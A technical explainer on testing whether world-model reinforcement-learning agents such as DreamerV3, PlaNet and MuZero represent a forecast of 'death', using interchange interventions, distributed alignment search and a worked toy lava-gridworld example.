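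Suppose the agent is one step from the lava and could instead turn aside and reach the goal three steps later. Stepping forward gives $r = -1$ and $c = 0$, a return of −1. Turning aside gives about $0.997^3 \approx 0.99$. Training raises the probability of actions whose return exceeds the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of the others, so the actor learns to turn. In this formula, ending an episode is bad only because it cuts off future reward, so an agent that expected to lose reward at every later step could learn to end the episode early.

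The flag also affects the latent state through training. The parts of the world model train together on a loss that includes the flag's prediction error, so that error changes the encoder and the memory as well as the small network that produces the flag. The latent state therefore tends to keep information that helps predict the end of an episode. Because the latent state is an input to both the flag network and the actor, a prediction of death could be encoded there, or it could form in the actor's own hidden layers, though the design guarantees neither.

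### Agents that search before they act

PlaNet, an earlier agent from the same line of work, has no actor and chooses every action by search (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*). At each time step, it samples many candidate action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution. For each sequence, it predicts one trajectory of latent states and adds up the predicted rewards. It then refits the distribution to the best-scoring sequences and repeats the process several times. It takes the first action of the average plan, then plans again from scratch after the next observation.

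PlaNet's decision-time graph runs from the latent state to the imagined states under each candidate plan, then to the predicted rewards, their totals and the action. Its predictions can therefore change what it does. In a grid-world version, raising the predicted reward for entering the lava from −1 to 0 might make a plan that crosses the lava the best one. But PlaNet doesn't predict whether an episode will continue, and its training loop runs every episode for a fixed number of steps. The grid-world version could represent death only as low predicted reward, and only if the lava lay within the planning horizon.

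*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which also searches. At each imagined step, its network learns to predict the reward, the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy (the moves that a search would favour). Training does not require its hidden state to reconstruct the image or match the true state of the game. MuZero also has no separate signal for the end of an episode, so its search can run past a terminal state, and the network learns to predict the same value at every step beyond it. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that in the board game Gomoku these values stay accurate as long as the search does not go too far past the end.

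MuZero can therefore represent death only as low return. For the lava, the predicted reward is −1 and the value afterwards is 0, a total of −1. The puddle also gives a reward of −1 but leaves the agent alive, with the goal three steps further on, so the total is about $-1 + 0.99 = -0.01$. MuZero can distinguish the two only by the size of the forecast return, so an account of its choice needs a variable for that return in place of the yes-or-no $D$.

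MuZero's forecasts reach the action through a search tree. Each simulation starts at the present state and picks moves that maximise a score. With 50 simulations, the number used for Atari games, the score is very nearly

$$Q(a) + 1.25\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average return the search has found after move $a$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $P(a)$ is the probability the policy network gives it. The agent then chooses its real move according to the counts $N(a)$.

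The move therefore depends on the imagined rewards and values and also on $P$, which the network computes from the present state without imagining anything. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) calls $P$ the "policy prior" and calls the policy that results from the search the "behavior policy".

The prior can hide the effect of the forecast on the agent's choice. Suppose past training has left the prior at 0.95 for turning aside and 0.05 for stepping forward, and an experimenter edits the search so that both moves have the same $Q$. The edit removes the forecast of loss, but the prior still determines how the 50 simulations are split, and stepping forward gets about two of them. If the agent samples in proportion to the counts, it steps forward about one time in 25, so an onlooker would still usually see it avoid the lava.

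The prior can be good enough to choose actions without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still performed well on the Atari games with a single simulation, which leaves the choice to the policy network. More search improved its scores only slightly, up to about 100 simulations, whereas longer search helped much more in Go. They suggest that the policy network had learned the benefits of search by the end of training.

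### Two readings of the lava sentence

"It turned because it predicted death" can be a claim about the agent's training history. On this reading, the world model predicted death in imagined rollouts, those predictions shaped the actor's weights, and the weights now produce the turn. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the Dreamer design "background planning" because the policy trains on imaginary trajectories.

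The sentence can also be a claim about the present, that some internal state now represents "forward means death" and the turn depends on that state. The historical claim can be true when this one is false. For example, an actor could learn from thousands of imagined deaths to turn whenever it sees lava and no boots, and then turn without predicting anything. The two-fact account would then describe its current behavior, even though its training involved death.

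The two claims need different experiments. To test the claim about the agent's history, one would retrain the actor inside an edited world model, with the flag held at 1 and the predicted reward at 0 wherever a rollout enters lava, and see whether the new agent still turns. Both edits are needed because a predicted reward of −1 would discourage the step even if the flag were held at 1. An interchange intervention on the finished agent tests only the claim about the present, because the weights already contain the effects of training.

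| Agent | What leads to the action at decision time | Present-tense reading of "it predicted death" |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Latent state, then actor | True only if the latent state or the actor's layers contain a forecast that the action depends on |
| PlaNet | Predicted rewards summed over imagined plans | At most "it predicted low reward" |
| MuZero | Search over predicted rewards and values, guided by a policy prior | At most "it predicted low return", and the prior may produce the turn without it |

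The design of PlaNet and MuZero doesn't make the present-tense sentence true of them either. If the goal lies to the left, the best plan turns left whether or not the square ahead is lava, so the low reward predicted for that square makes no difference to the choice. But in these agents an experimenter knows where to find the predicted reward, because the network outputs it as a labelled number. In DreamerV3 the prediction, if it exists, has no label, so the experimenter has to search for it.

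### Single units and whole layers

The simplest way to search is to run interchange interventions on one unit or group of units at a time. A layer of 16 units has 65,535 non-empty groups, and each further unit roughly doubles that number. Researchers therefore test only some groups, such as blocks of neighbouring units, and may miss the right one. The method also assumes that each variable is stored in its own separate units, which may not be true in a trained network.

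At the other extreme, one can copy the whole latent state. This is easy but reveals very little about DreamerV3. The actor has no other input, so after the swap the agent does whatever it would have done in the source. The prediction account implies the same action, because it makes the turn depend only on $D$. Any agent whose behavior matches the account will therefore get a perfect score, whatever happens inside it.

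The account needs a second variable that copying the whole state would also change. Let $G$ be the side the goal is on, and suppose that whenever the agent turns, it turns towards the goal. In the base, the floor is clear and the goal is on the left. In the source, there is lava ahead, the agent has no boots, and the goal is on the right. If the experimenter copies only the forecast of death, $D$, from the source into the base, the account predicts that the agent will turn left. If the experimenter copies the whole state, the goal's position is copied too, and the agent turns right. Only a part of the state that carries $D$ without $G$ gives the predicted result, so the experimenter can now distinguish such a part from a larger one that carries both.

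### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of the network's state that carries the agent's prediction. It searches among directions in that state, including directions that combine many units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Instead of testing one group of units after another, DAS uses gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains the network.

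For the lava agent, the procedure would run as follows.

1. The experimenter freezes the agent and the account, picks a vector $x$ of $n$ internal numbers to work on and a subspace size $k$, and starts with a random rotation matrix $R$.
2. The experimenter draws a base and a source, for example the clear floor and the lava above. The account gives the target: set $D$ to its source value, leave $G$ at its base value, and read off the move, "turn left".
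3. The agent runs on both inputs, which gives the vectors $x_b$ and $x_s$. The procedure rotates both, replaces the first $k$ numbers of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and rotates the result back. With $\Pi$ as the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new vector is
$$x' = x_b + R^{-1}\,\Pi\,R\,(x_s - x_b).$$
4. The agent continues its run from $x'$ and produces action probabilities. A loss measures how far these are from the target move.
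5. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce the loss, keeping it a rotation. Nothing else changes. The procedure returns to step 2 with another pair.

When $k = 1$, the formula moves the base state along one direction until its component along that direction equals the source's, and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The loss has to be smooth, such as cross-entropy, which falls as the agent gives the target move more probability. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the agent does what the account predicts. Because it only counts hits and misses, gradient descent can't optimize it, so it is used as the final score.

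The small network that stores two bits after a 20-degree rotation, mentioned earlier, shows why the rotation matters. It outputs "yes" only if both inputs are 1, so we may read the inputs as "lava ahead" and "no boots" and the output as "turn". Its hidden units are

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it turns if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above 0. Take as base a clear floor without boots, $(0,1)$, and as source lava without boots, $(1,1)$. Copying the lava record should make the agent turn. The source value of $h_1$ is 0.60. With that value in place and the base's $h_2 = 0.94$, the output is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, and the agent walks on. If the experimenter first rotates the pair back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and rotates forward again, the units become 0.60 and 1.28. The output is 0.08, and the agent turns.

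In DreamerV3, only the actor lies between the latent state and the action probabilities, and gradients pass through it easily. In MuZero, each simulation picks the highest-scoring branch, which blocks the gradient. For MuZero, one could instead fit the rotation to the network's predicted values or its policy prior, and run the full search only to score the result.

### The first tests of DAS

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the task with two pairs of objects. They trained a three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly, then compared three accounts of how it did so, all of which give the right answer for every input. The first is the natural algorithm, which checks whether each pair matches. The second computes only whether the first pair matches. The third stores only the identity of the first object and does the rest in the last step.

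For the account with both checks, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, compared with about 0.50 for chance. The best alignment from the search over groups of units reached 0.60, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest alignment to individual units gave 0.73. The account that stores the first object stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer. In the second and third layers, even the account with both checks never rose above 0.67, so the checks were harder to find there than in the first layer.

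The score also rose with the size of the subspaces. In a layer of 16 units, one dimension per check gave 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. With eight dimensions each, the two subspaces fill the whole layer, so I would put more weight on the 0.97, which left 12 of the 16 dimensions untouched. All of these scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three runs and was measured on the data used to fit the rotation.

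The next experiment bears directly on the lava accounts. Geiger and colleagues tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and a "not" in both sentences reverses the relation. Their account had one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for the negation. DAS found a perfect alignment in the ninth layer.

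They then held the first rotation fixed and learned a second one within the subspace for the word relation, to test whether that subspace split into parts that store the identities of the words. It did, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words separately, and a later layer could work out the relation between them. The same test on the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.50, so that network had stored whether the two objects matched without storing which objects they were.

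A subspace that appears to encode "predicts death" could instead, as in BERT, contain a lava record and a boots record side by side, which is the two-fact account. The second rotation is a systematic version of the earlier proposal to set one record without the other, and the experimenter doesn't need to know in advance where each record lies.

As a control, the group ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The group interpreted the result as showing that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, but the rise in the larger networks suggests that this limit weakens as the searched space grows.

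### How the methods compare on language models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares five ways of locating a variable on the same tasks and with fixed pairs of inputs. One is DAS, and the simplest swaps the full vector. The other three each learn which items to swap from a different list: the ordinary units, the principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features with few active at a time. The models were small by current standards, and the largest was Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

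The benchmark's input pairs serve the same purpose as the goal's position in the lava example. One task asks a multiple-choice question, and the account has separate variables for the position of the right answer and its letter. The base question has options A to D, with the fourth correct. The source question labels its options E, Z, F and L, with the third correct. Copying the position from the source should make the model answer C, the third letter of the base, while copying the letter should make it answer F, so a location that carries both variables cannot satisfy both predictions.

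The table gives the IIA in percent for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer position | Answer letter | Continent of a city | Carried one in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected units | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
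| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the best average in every column. Mueller and colleagues do not find this surprising, since only DAS uses the account to guide how it learns its directions. They treat its score as a ceiling for comparison with methods that find features without an account. Autoencoder features did no better overall than ordinary units, which matters to anyone hoping to pick a "death" feature from a ready-made list.

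The bracketed figures are less favourable to DAS. For the answer letter, the full vector scores 100 at its best layer. This is another case of the complete swap, because at some layer the vector holds little that matters except the answer, and any method then succeeds. DAS has an advantage where a vector holds several variables at once, as a world-model agent's latent state almost certainly does.

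No method did well at locating the variable for the carried one. In the account, 17 + 25 carries a one and 30 + 47 does not, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The methods scored at chance on Gemma-2, a smaller model, and showed only a faint sign of success on Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

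*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a follow-up competition in which one team added non-linear steps to the training of DAS. On Llama-3.1, the average score for a city's country rose from 58 to 70 and for its continent from 75 to 84. Multiple choice gained a few points, and the carried one did not improve. The organisers ask for more controls before anyone treats these gains as evidence that the method locates variables better, because a flexible enough map can find variables that the model does not have.

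All of this evidence comes from language models that answer in words. I see no reason why DAS would work worse on an actor with four or five possible moves, but the benchmark did not include one.

### What to fix before the fitting starts

Every choice left open adds another chance of finding a high score by luck. Four sites, three time steps and five subspace sizes make 60 fits, and the best of 60 scores will look good even if none of the locations plays the role of $D$. The experimenter should settle these choices in advance or make them on data set aside for that purpose.

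In DreamerV3, both halves of the latent state may encode the danger. The current image enters through $z_t$, while $h_t$ retains information about lava the agent saw a moment earlier. If the experimenter edits only one half, the other may still make the agent turn. $z_t$ also consists of discrete codes, so a rotated swap can produce values between the codes that the actor has never received. A hidden layer of the actor avoids both problems because it combines the two halves into continuous values.

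But the actor's layers are on a separate branch and affect the world model's prediction for the next imagined step only through the chosen move. The earlier test for telling a forecast from a decision required that a change in $D$ also change that prediction, so a site in the actor's layers would fail by construction. If we want to call the state a forecast, we should look for it in $(h_t, z_t)$, which the actor and the world model both take as input.

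**The time step.** The agent may settle on its route when the lava first comes into view, several moves before it reaches the edge, in which case an edit at the edge would come too late. An edit at the first sighting may have effects well after the edited step, because an edit in DreamerV3 can carry forward through the recurrent memory (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RolloutFaith*). The experimenter should therefore specify both the step to edit and the step at which to read the move. PlaNet and MuZero also have imagined time steps. The forecast for the lava square appears in every imagined plan that crosses it, so the experimenter needs a rule for editing the forecast in all of these plans.

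A yes-or-no variable could fit in a one-dimensional subspace. Larger subspaces score higher partly because they can also hold other information, such as the goal's side or the whole decision. It is sensible to report the score for several sizes, as the DAS experiments did, and to prefer the smallest subspace that scores nearly as well as the largest.

Using a rotation as the map assumes little, but it can miss a variable that the network stores along a curve. A non-linear map can catch more, but it is open to the doubts that Arad and colleagues raise. One reasonable order is to start with a rotation, and to try a non-linear map only with a control that measures how well the same map does on a network without the variable.

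The experimenter should fit the rotation on some situations and score it on others. Neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical, so the split has to be by map, and the test maps should place lava, boots and goal in arrangements that were not used for fitting. The benchmark goes further for one of its tasks and includes a private test set whose names and objects don't appear in its public training or test data. For the lava agent, the equivalent would be to test on hazards that were not used to find the location, such as the cliff or the acid pool.

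## Running interchange interventions, with a worked lava example

The experimenter first picks a site, a part of the network that may carry the forecast of death. Each trial then uses two situations and compares what the agent does with what the account predicts.

### Definition and procedure

Let $M$ be the network, $X$ the site, $b$ the base and $s$ the source. Running the network on the source gives the site some value $x_s$. The interchange intervention is the run

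$$\mathrm{Solve}(M_{b,\;X\leftarrow x_s}), \qquad x_s = \text{the value of } X \text{ in } \mathrm{Solve}(M_s).$$

We apply the same operation to the account $M^*$. We run it on the source to get the value $d_s$ of its variable $D$, then run it on the base with $D$ set to $d_s$. A trial is a match if the network and the account produce the same action, and IIA is the share of trials that match.

Geiger and colleagues require the intervention site to lie inside the network, since overwriting the input would only put the agent in a different situation. Their definition also assumes that no variable feeds back into itself. A recurrent agent meets this condition if we count its memory at each time step as a separate variable.

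To test a site for $D$, the experimenter does the following:

1. Choose a base and a source, and work out from the account alone which action should follow.
2. Run the agent on the source and record the value of the site.
3. Run the agent on the base, replace the site's value with the recorded one, and let everything downstream compute from it.
4. Read the action.
5. Compare it with the prediction from step 1 and count a match or a miss.

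Step 1 requires a complete account, so researchers typically specify the whole high-level model before they start, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes.

The experimenter doesn't need to know beforehand what the recorded numbers mean. Geiger and colleagues label them from the runs, counting an internal value as $D = 1$ if it arises on an input for which the account computes $D = 1$. If two inputs produce the same value at the site but the account computes different values of $D$ for them, the labelling fails, and the account is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment. The experimenter can see this before patching anything.

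### A toy agent, pair by pair

The agent in this example is simple enough to check by hand. Its latent state has two numbers, $z_1 = L$ for the lava and $z_2 = B$ for the boots. The actor turns aside if $z_1 - z_2 > 0.5$. A separate "death head" outputs 1 if $z_1 - z_2 > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. No other part of the agent uses this output.

We write each situation as $(L, B)$, so the four inputs are $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The agent turns only at $(1,0)$, lava without boots. Each input can be the base or the source, which gives 16 ordered pairs.

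Under the prediction account, where the agent turns if and only if it forecasts death, copying $D$ from the source gives $T = D_s$. The agent should therefore turn whenever the source is $(1,0)$, whatever the base. Four sites are candidates for $D$: the death head's output, $z_1$ alone, the direction $z_1 - z_2$, and the whole latent state. To patch the direction, the experimenter takes the difference from the source and keeps the sum from the base:

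$$z_1' = \frac{(z_1+z_2)_b + (z_1-z_2)_s}{2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{(z_1+z_2)_b - (z_1-z_2)_s}{2}.$$

This is the rotated swap that DAS performs, with a rotation of 45 degrees and a subspace of one dimension.

The base is lava without boots, $(1,0)$, and the source is clear floor without boots, $(0,0)$. The account predicts that the agent walks on after the interchange.

- Patching the death head changes its output from 1 to 0. The actor still computes $1 - 0 = 1$ and turns, which is a miss.
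- Patching $z_1$ gives the state $(0,0)$, and the agent walks on.
- Patching the direction gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The difference is 0, and the agent walks on.
- Patching the whole state gives $(0,0)$ again, with the same result.

When the base is $(0,0)$ and the source is lava with boots, $(1,1)$, the account predicts no turn because neither situation is dangerous. Patching $z_1$ gives $(1,0)$, and the agent turns even though the floor is clear. The opposite error occurs when the base is $(1,1)$ and the source is $(1,0)$. The account predicts a turn, but $z_1$ is 1 in both, so patching it changes nothing and the agent walks on. Patching the direction instead gives $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the agent turns as predicted, although no input produces that state.

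The table shows all 16 pairs, with 1 for a turn and misses in bold.

| Base | Source | Account | Death head | $z_1$ | $z_1 - z_2$ | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | (1,0) | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
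| (0,1) | (1,0) | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (0,0) | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | 0 | **1** | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
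| **Matches** | | | 10 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The death head predicts death correctly in all four situations, so no probe could be more accurate, but patching it never changes the move. Its 10 matches come from pairs in which base and source lead to the same move anyway. Any site that the actor does not use would get the same 10, so a raw score needs a correction for chance.

The labelling rule had already ruled out $z_1$ because $z_1$ is 1 at lava with or without boots, while $D$ differs between the two cases. Even so, $z_1$ passes three-quarters of the trials.

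### Why the whole state passes

As with DreamerV3, a whole-state patch makes the agent repeat its move from the source. The 16 trials are therefore four observations of the unpatched agent, each repeated four times, and they test only whether it turns when it faces lava without boots and walks on otherwise. The result gives no specific evidence about death, because an agent that looked up its move in a stored list of the four situations would also score 16.

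Patching the direction is more informative, because it shows that the move depends only on the difference between $z_1$ and $z_2$, not on their sum. But the actor compares this difference with its threshold, so copying the difference also copies the decision. For any actor that thresholds a weighted sum of its inputs, a patch along the weight vector will reproduce the source's move.

The toy agent passes the earlier test for distinguishing a forecast from a decision, which requires the world model's prediction to change along with $D$. The death head computes its output from the latent state, so patching the direction in the latent state changes that output together with the move in all 16 pairs.

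Here too, varying the goal's position reveals the problem with patching the whole state. Suppose a third number, $z_3$, records which side the goal is on, and the agent turns towards the goal whenever it turns. There are then eight inputs and 64 pairs. Patching the direction $z_1 - z_2$ still gives a match in all 64 pairs. Patching the whole state gives a match in 56. In the other eight, the source has lava without boots, and the goal is on different sides in the source and the base.

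### Two accounts with perfect scores

The two-fact account, in which the agent keeps separate records of lava and boots, also fits the toy agent perfectly. Let $z_1$ correspond to the lava record $R_L$ and $z_2$ to the boots record $R_B$. If the experimenter copies only $R_L$ from the source into the base, the account predicts a turn when the source has lava and the base has no boots. Patching only $z_1$ matches this prediction in all 16 pairs. Patching only $z_2$ also matches the account's prediction for copying $R_B$ in all 16 pairs.

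The experimenter can also take the lava record from one source and the boots record from another, which makes $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ trials, all of which match. The number of trials grows quickly with the number of inputs and sources. For a hand-built network on the task with two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues count 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources.

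In the table, $z_1$ therefore fails four trials if we interpret it as a forecast of death, but none if we interpret it as a record of lava. The agent's moves are the same under both interpretations, and only the account's predictions differ.

The two accounts are compatible because the prediction account is a coarser version of the two-fact account. It merges the two records into one variable $D$, which is 1 only when the records are $(1,0)$. The merge loses nothing that matters to the move, which depends on the records only through whether they are $(1,0)$. Every intervention on $D$ corresponds to setting both records together. We can't go the other way and recover the records from $D$, since $D = 0$ doesn't determine whether the agent had registered lava.

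The prediction account and the two-fact account would conflict if the prediction account included the claim that the agent keeps only a single verdict. Consider a second agent whose latent state is one number, $d$, which is 1 at lava without boots and 0 otherwise. Its actor turns if $d = 1$. If we treat $d$ as the forecast $D$, all 16 patches produce the predicted action, but if we treat it as the lava record, only 12 do. For example, copying $d$ from lava with boots into clear floor without boots leaves the agent walking, while the two-fact account predicts a turn. So the prediction account fits both agents, but the two-fact account fits only the one that keeps two records.

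"It turned because it predicted death" is then only loosely true of the first agent. "It turned because it had registered lava and no boots" is more informative, because it also lets us predict what happens when someone changes only one of those records.

### Choosing the pairs

The score depends on which pairs the experimenter includes. If the agent never wears boots during the test, only two inputs and four pairs remain. The table compares the scores on those four pairs, on the full set, and on the six pairs where the account predicts a different move from the agent's move on the unpatched base.

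| Site | All 16 pairs | 4 pairs without boots | 6 pairs with a predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| $z_1$ | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| $z_1 - z_2$ | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Whole state | 16 | 4 | 6 |

On inputs without boots, the lava record looks like a perfect forecast of death. Lava with boots is the most useful input because it appears in three of the four pairs where $z_1$ fails. The six pairs with a predicted change show most clearly that the death head does not affect the action.

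A random sample from ordinary play would contain few of these pairs. If lava without boots makes up one step in 20, base and source lead to the same move in about 90% of random pairs. In all of those, intervening on a site that the model doesn't use later will still produce the predicted move. IIA is measured over a probability distribution of interventions, which Geiger and colleagues leave to the experimenter to choose. A claim about lava needs a distribution in which lava, boots and bare feet are all common.

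To separate two rival readings of a site, the experimenter can write down what each reading predicts for every pair and keep the pairs where the predictions differ. The readings "$z_1$ is the forecast of death" and "$z_1$ is the lava record" predict different results when the source has lava and exactly one of the two situations has boots. In all four such pairs, $z_1$ matches the lava reading. To separate "the site carries $D$ alone" from "the site also carries the goal's side", the source must have lava without boots, and the goal must be on different sides in the source and the base.

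Pairs that use the same input as base and source check the experimental setup. The patch replaces a value with itself, so the agent's behaviour should not change. If it does, the code has a fault or some randomness is uncontrolled. IIA on these pairs reduces to ordinary accuracy.

### Fixing the random draws

The toy agent always does the same thing in the same situation, but DreamerV3 samples its latent code $z_t$ from a probability distribution and then samples its action from the actor's probabilities. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the code's distributions, so the code is never fully predictable.

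Randomness can look like an effect of the patch. Suppose the actor turns with probability 0.9 and the patch has no effect. If the patched and unpatched runs use separate random draws, their actions will differ in $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of trials. Using the same draw for both runs eliminates these differences.

The remedy is to store the random numbers from the unpatched run and reuse them in the patched run. To choose among several codes, one can add an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each code's log probability and pick the code with the largest total, which selects each code with the right probability. With the same Gumbel numbers in both runs, the chosen code changes only if the patch shifts the probabilities enough to give a different code the largest total.

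Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, set out this scheme for world models that generate video. They label each stored draw with its time step, so the patched run uses the same draw at step 12 as the unpatched run, even if it used more or fewer random numbers before then. The draws are known exactly because the model generated the original run, whereas someone working from a recording would have to infer them. *Look Back* (2026) describes earlier work by Oberst and Sontag that relied on inferring Gumbel noise in this way. *Twin Rollouts* illustrates the scheme only in a small grid world and leaves larger experiments for later, but the method doesn't depend on the size of the model.

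Sharing draws does not alter the average effect. If $Y$ is the outcome with the patch and $Y_0$ the outcome without it, the mean of $Y - Y_0$ is the difference of the two means either way. What changes is the spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - Y_0) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_0) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, Y_0).$$

Separate draws make the last term zero, while shared draws usually make it positive. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) applies this to simulated firefighting agents, comparing the reward with and without one agent's contribution. Each comparison uses 256 independent pairs of draws, and in 196 cases the sampled variance under shared draws was exactly zero. The experiment also saves the simulator's full state, including its random number generators, at the moment being tested. An interchange experiment on a lava agent needs a similar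 snapshot if it follows the agent for more than one step, because the environment may be random too.

A trial with one stored set of random draws establishes only what the patch did in that run. To make a claim about the agent in general, the experimenter has to repeat the trial with many sets. Yao and colleagues patched three kinds of world model, using three sets of draws per event. They averaged within each episode or level before averaging across them, so that an episode with more events did not count for more. To check their controls, they restored every altered part of the state to its unpatched value one step after the edit. In every run they audited, the rest of the rollout then matched the unpatched one exactly.

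In DreamerV3, a partial swap on a finished code can produce a value between valid codes. Yao and colleagues instead replaced the scores from which DreamerV3 samples the code, so the result was always a valid code. They edited the scores that the model computes in imagination, from memory alone. For an agent acting in its environment, the corresponding scores to patch are the encoder's, which also depend on the current image.

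### Comparing action probabilities

Even with shared draws, one sampled action is weak evidence of how much the patch changed the agent's policy. The actor outputs a probability for every action, and the experimenter can read those probabilities directly.

Suppose the toy actor has a soft threshold, so that it turns with probability $1/(1 + e^{-8(z_1 - z_2 - 0.5)})$. Without boots, this probability is 0.98 at lava and 0.02 on clear floor. If an imperfect patch raises $z_1 - z_2$ from 0 to only 0.4, the probability of a turn rises from 0.02 to 0.31, but the most likely action is still to walk on, so the trial is a miss. A patch that reaches 0.6 gives a probability of 0.69 and counts as a match, although the agent is still much less likely to turn than it would be at real lava. IIA gives these two similar patches opposite scores, which is a good reason to report the probabilities as well.

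A yes-or-no account doesn't specify how large the probability should be. One way to get a target is to do a reference run, in which the unpatched agent receives a real input with the combination of values the patch is meant to create. If the forecast comes from a source with the goal on the right and the base has the goal on the left, that input has lava ahead, no boots, and the goal on the left. The experimenter then measures how far the patched probabilities are from those of the reference run, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026) uses a similar reference, comparing a patched world model with the same model after it has taken in an edited observation in the ordinary way.

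### Patching one step or several

In the five-by-five grid, one wrong move kills an agent standing next to the lava, so patching that step is enough. If the agent is still two squares away, a single patch may appear to fail, because the agent takes one step forward, sees the lava again in the next image, and turns.

With a variable for each time step, the account predicts that an agent patched once will take one step forward and then turn. Let $D_t = 1$ if there is lava in the agent's path and the agent has no boots at time $t$, and let $T_t = D_t$. Setting $D_t$ to 0 has no effect on $D_{t+1}$, because the account computes $D_{t+1}$ afresh from the lava and the boots. An agent that kept walking into the lava after one patch would contradict this account. It might be relying on a memory of its earlier forecast, and the account would then need an arrow from $D_t$ to $D_{t+1}$.

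DreamerV3 has such a memory. At each step it computes

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim q(z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1}, x_{t+1}),$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the new image. The image overwrites a patch to $z_t$ in the sense that the encoder draws a new code at every step. But the patched code and the action that followed from it have already entered $h_{t+1}$, and the encoder reads $h_{t+1}$ as well. *VIGOR* (2026), which concerns agents that face altered camera images, describes the same two routes for a disturbance of the image: one through the current code to the current action, and another through the memory to later steps.

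Yao and colleagues measured how long such an effect lasts when no new images arrive. At a single step, they replaced the scores for DreamerV3's code with ones computed from the real image, then let the model run on its own. On Crafter, a simplified survival game, this improved the predicted picture by 2.7 percentage points at the edited step and by an average of 1.2 points over the next eight. Most of the effect survived when they restored the later code to its unpatched value, but it disappeared when they restored the memory. This suggests that a patch's effect could at least partly outlast the next observation in a real environment, though their rollouts included no observations after the edit and they did not measure an actor's choices.

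A patch can also keep its effect after the change moves to other directions in the model's state. Chen and Liu patched a recurrent world model of two moving objects, changing its 192-number state within a four-dimensional subspace, and then let it run for 12 steps without observations. After a single step, only 0.8–13.7% of the change (measured by squared length) still lay in the original subspace. When they carried the four directions forward through the model's own dynamics, the resulting subspace contained 86.9–97.4% of it, and the change still steered the predictions. A rotation that finds the forecast of death in the memory at one step may therefore miss it at the next, so the experimenter should fit the site again, or at least check it, at each step where it is used.

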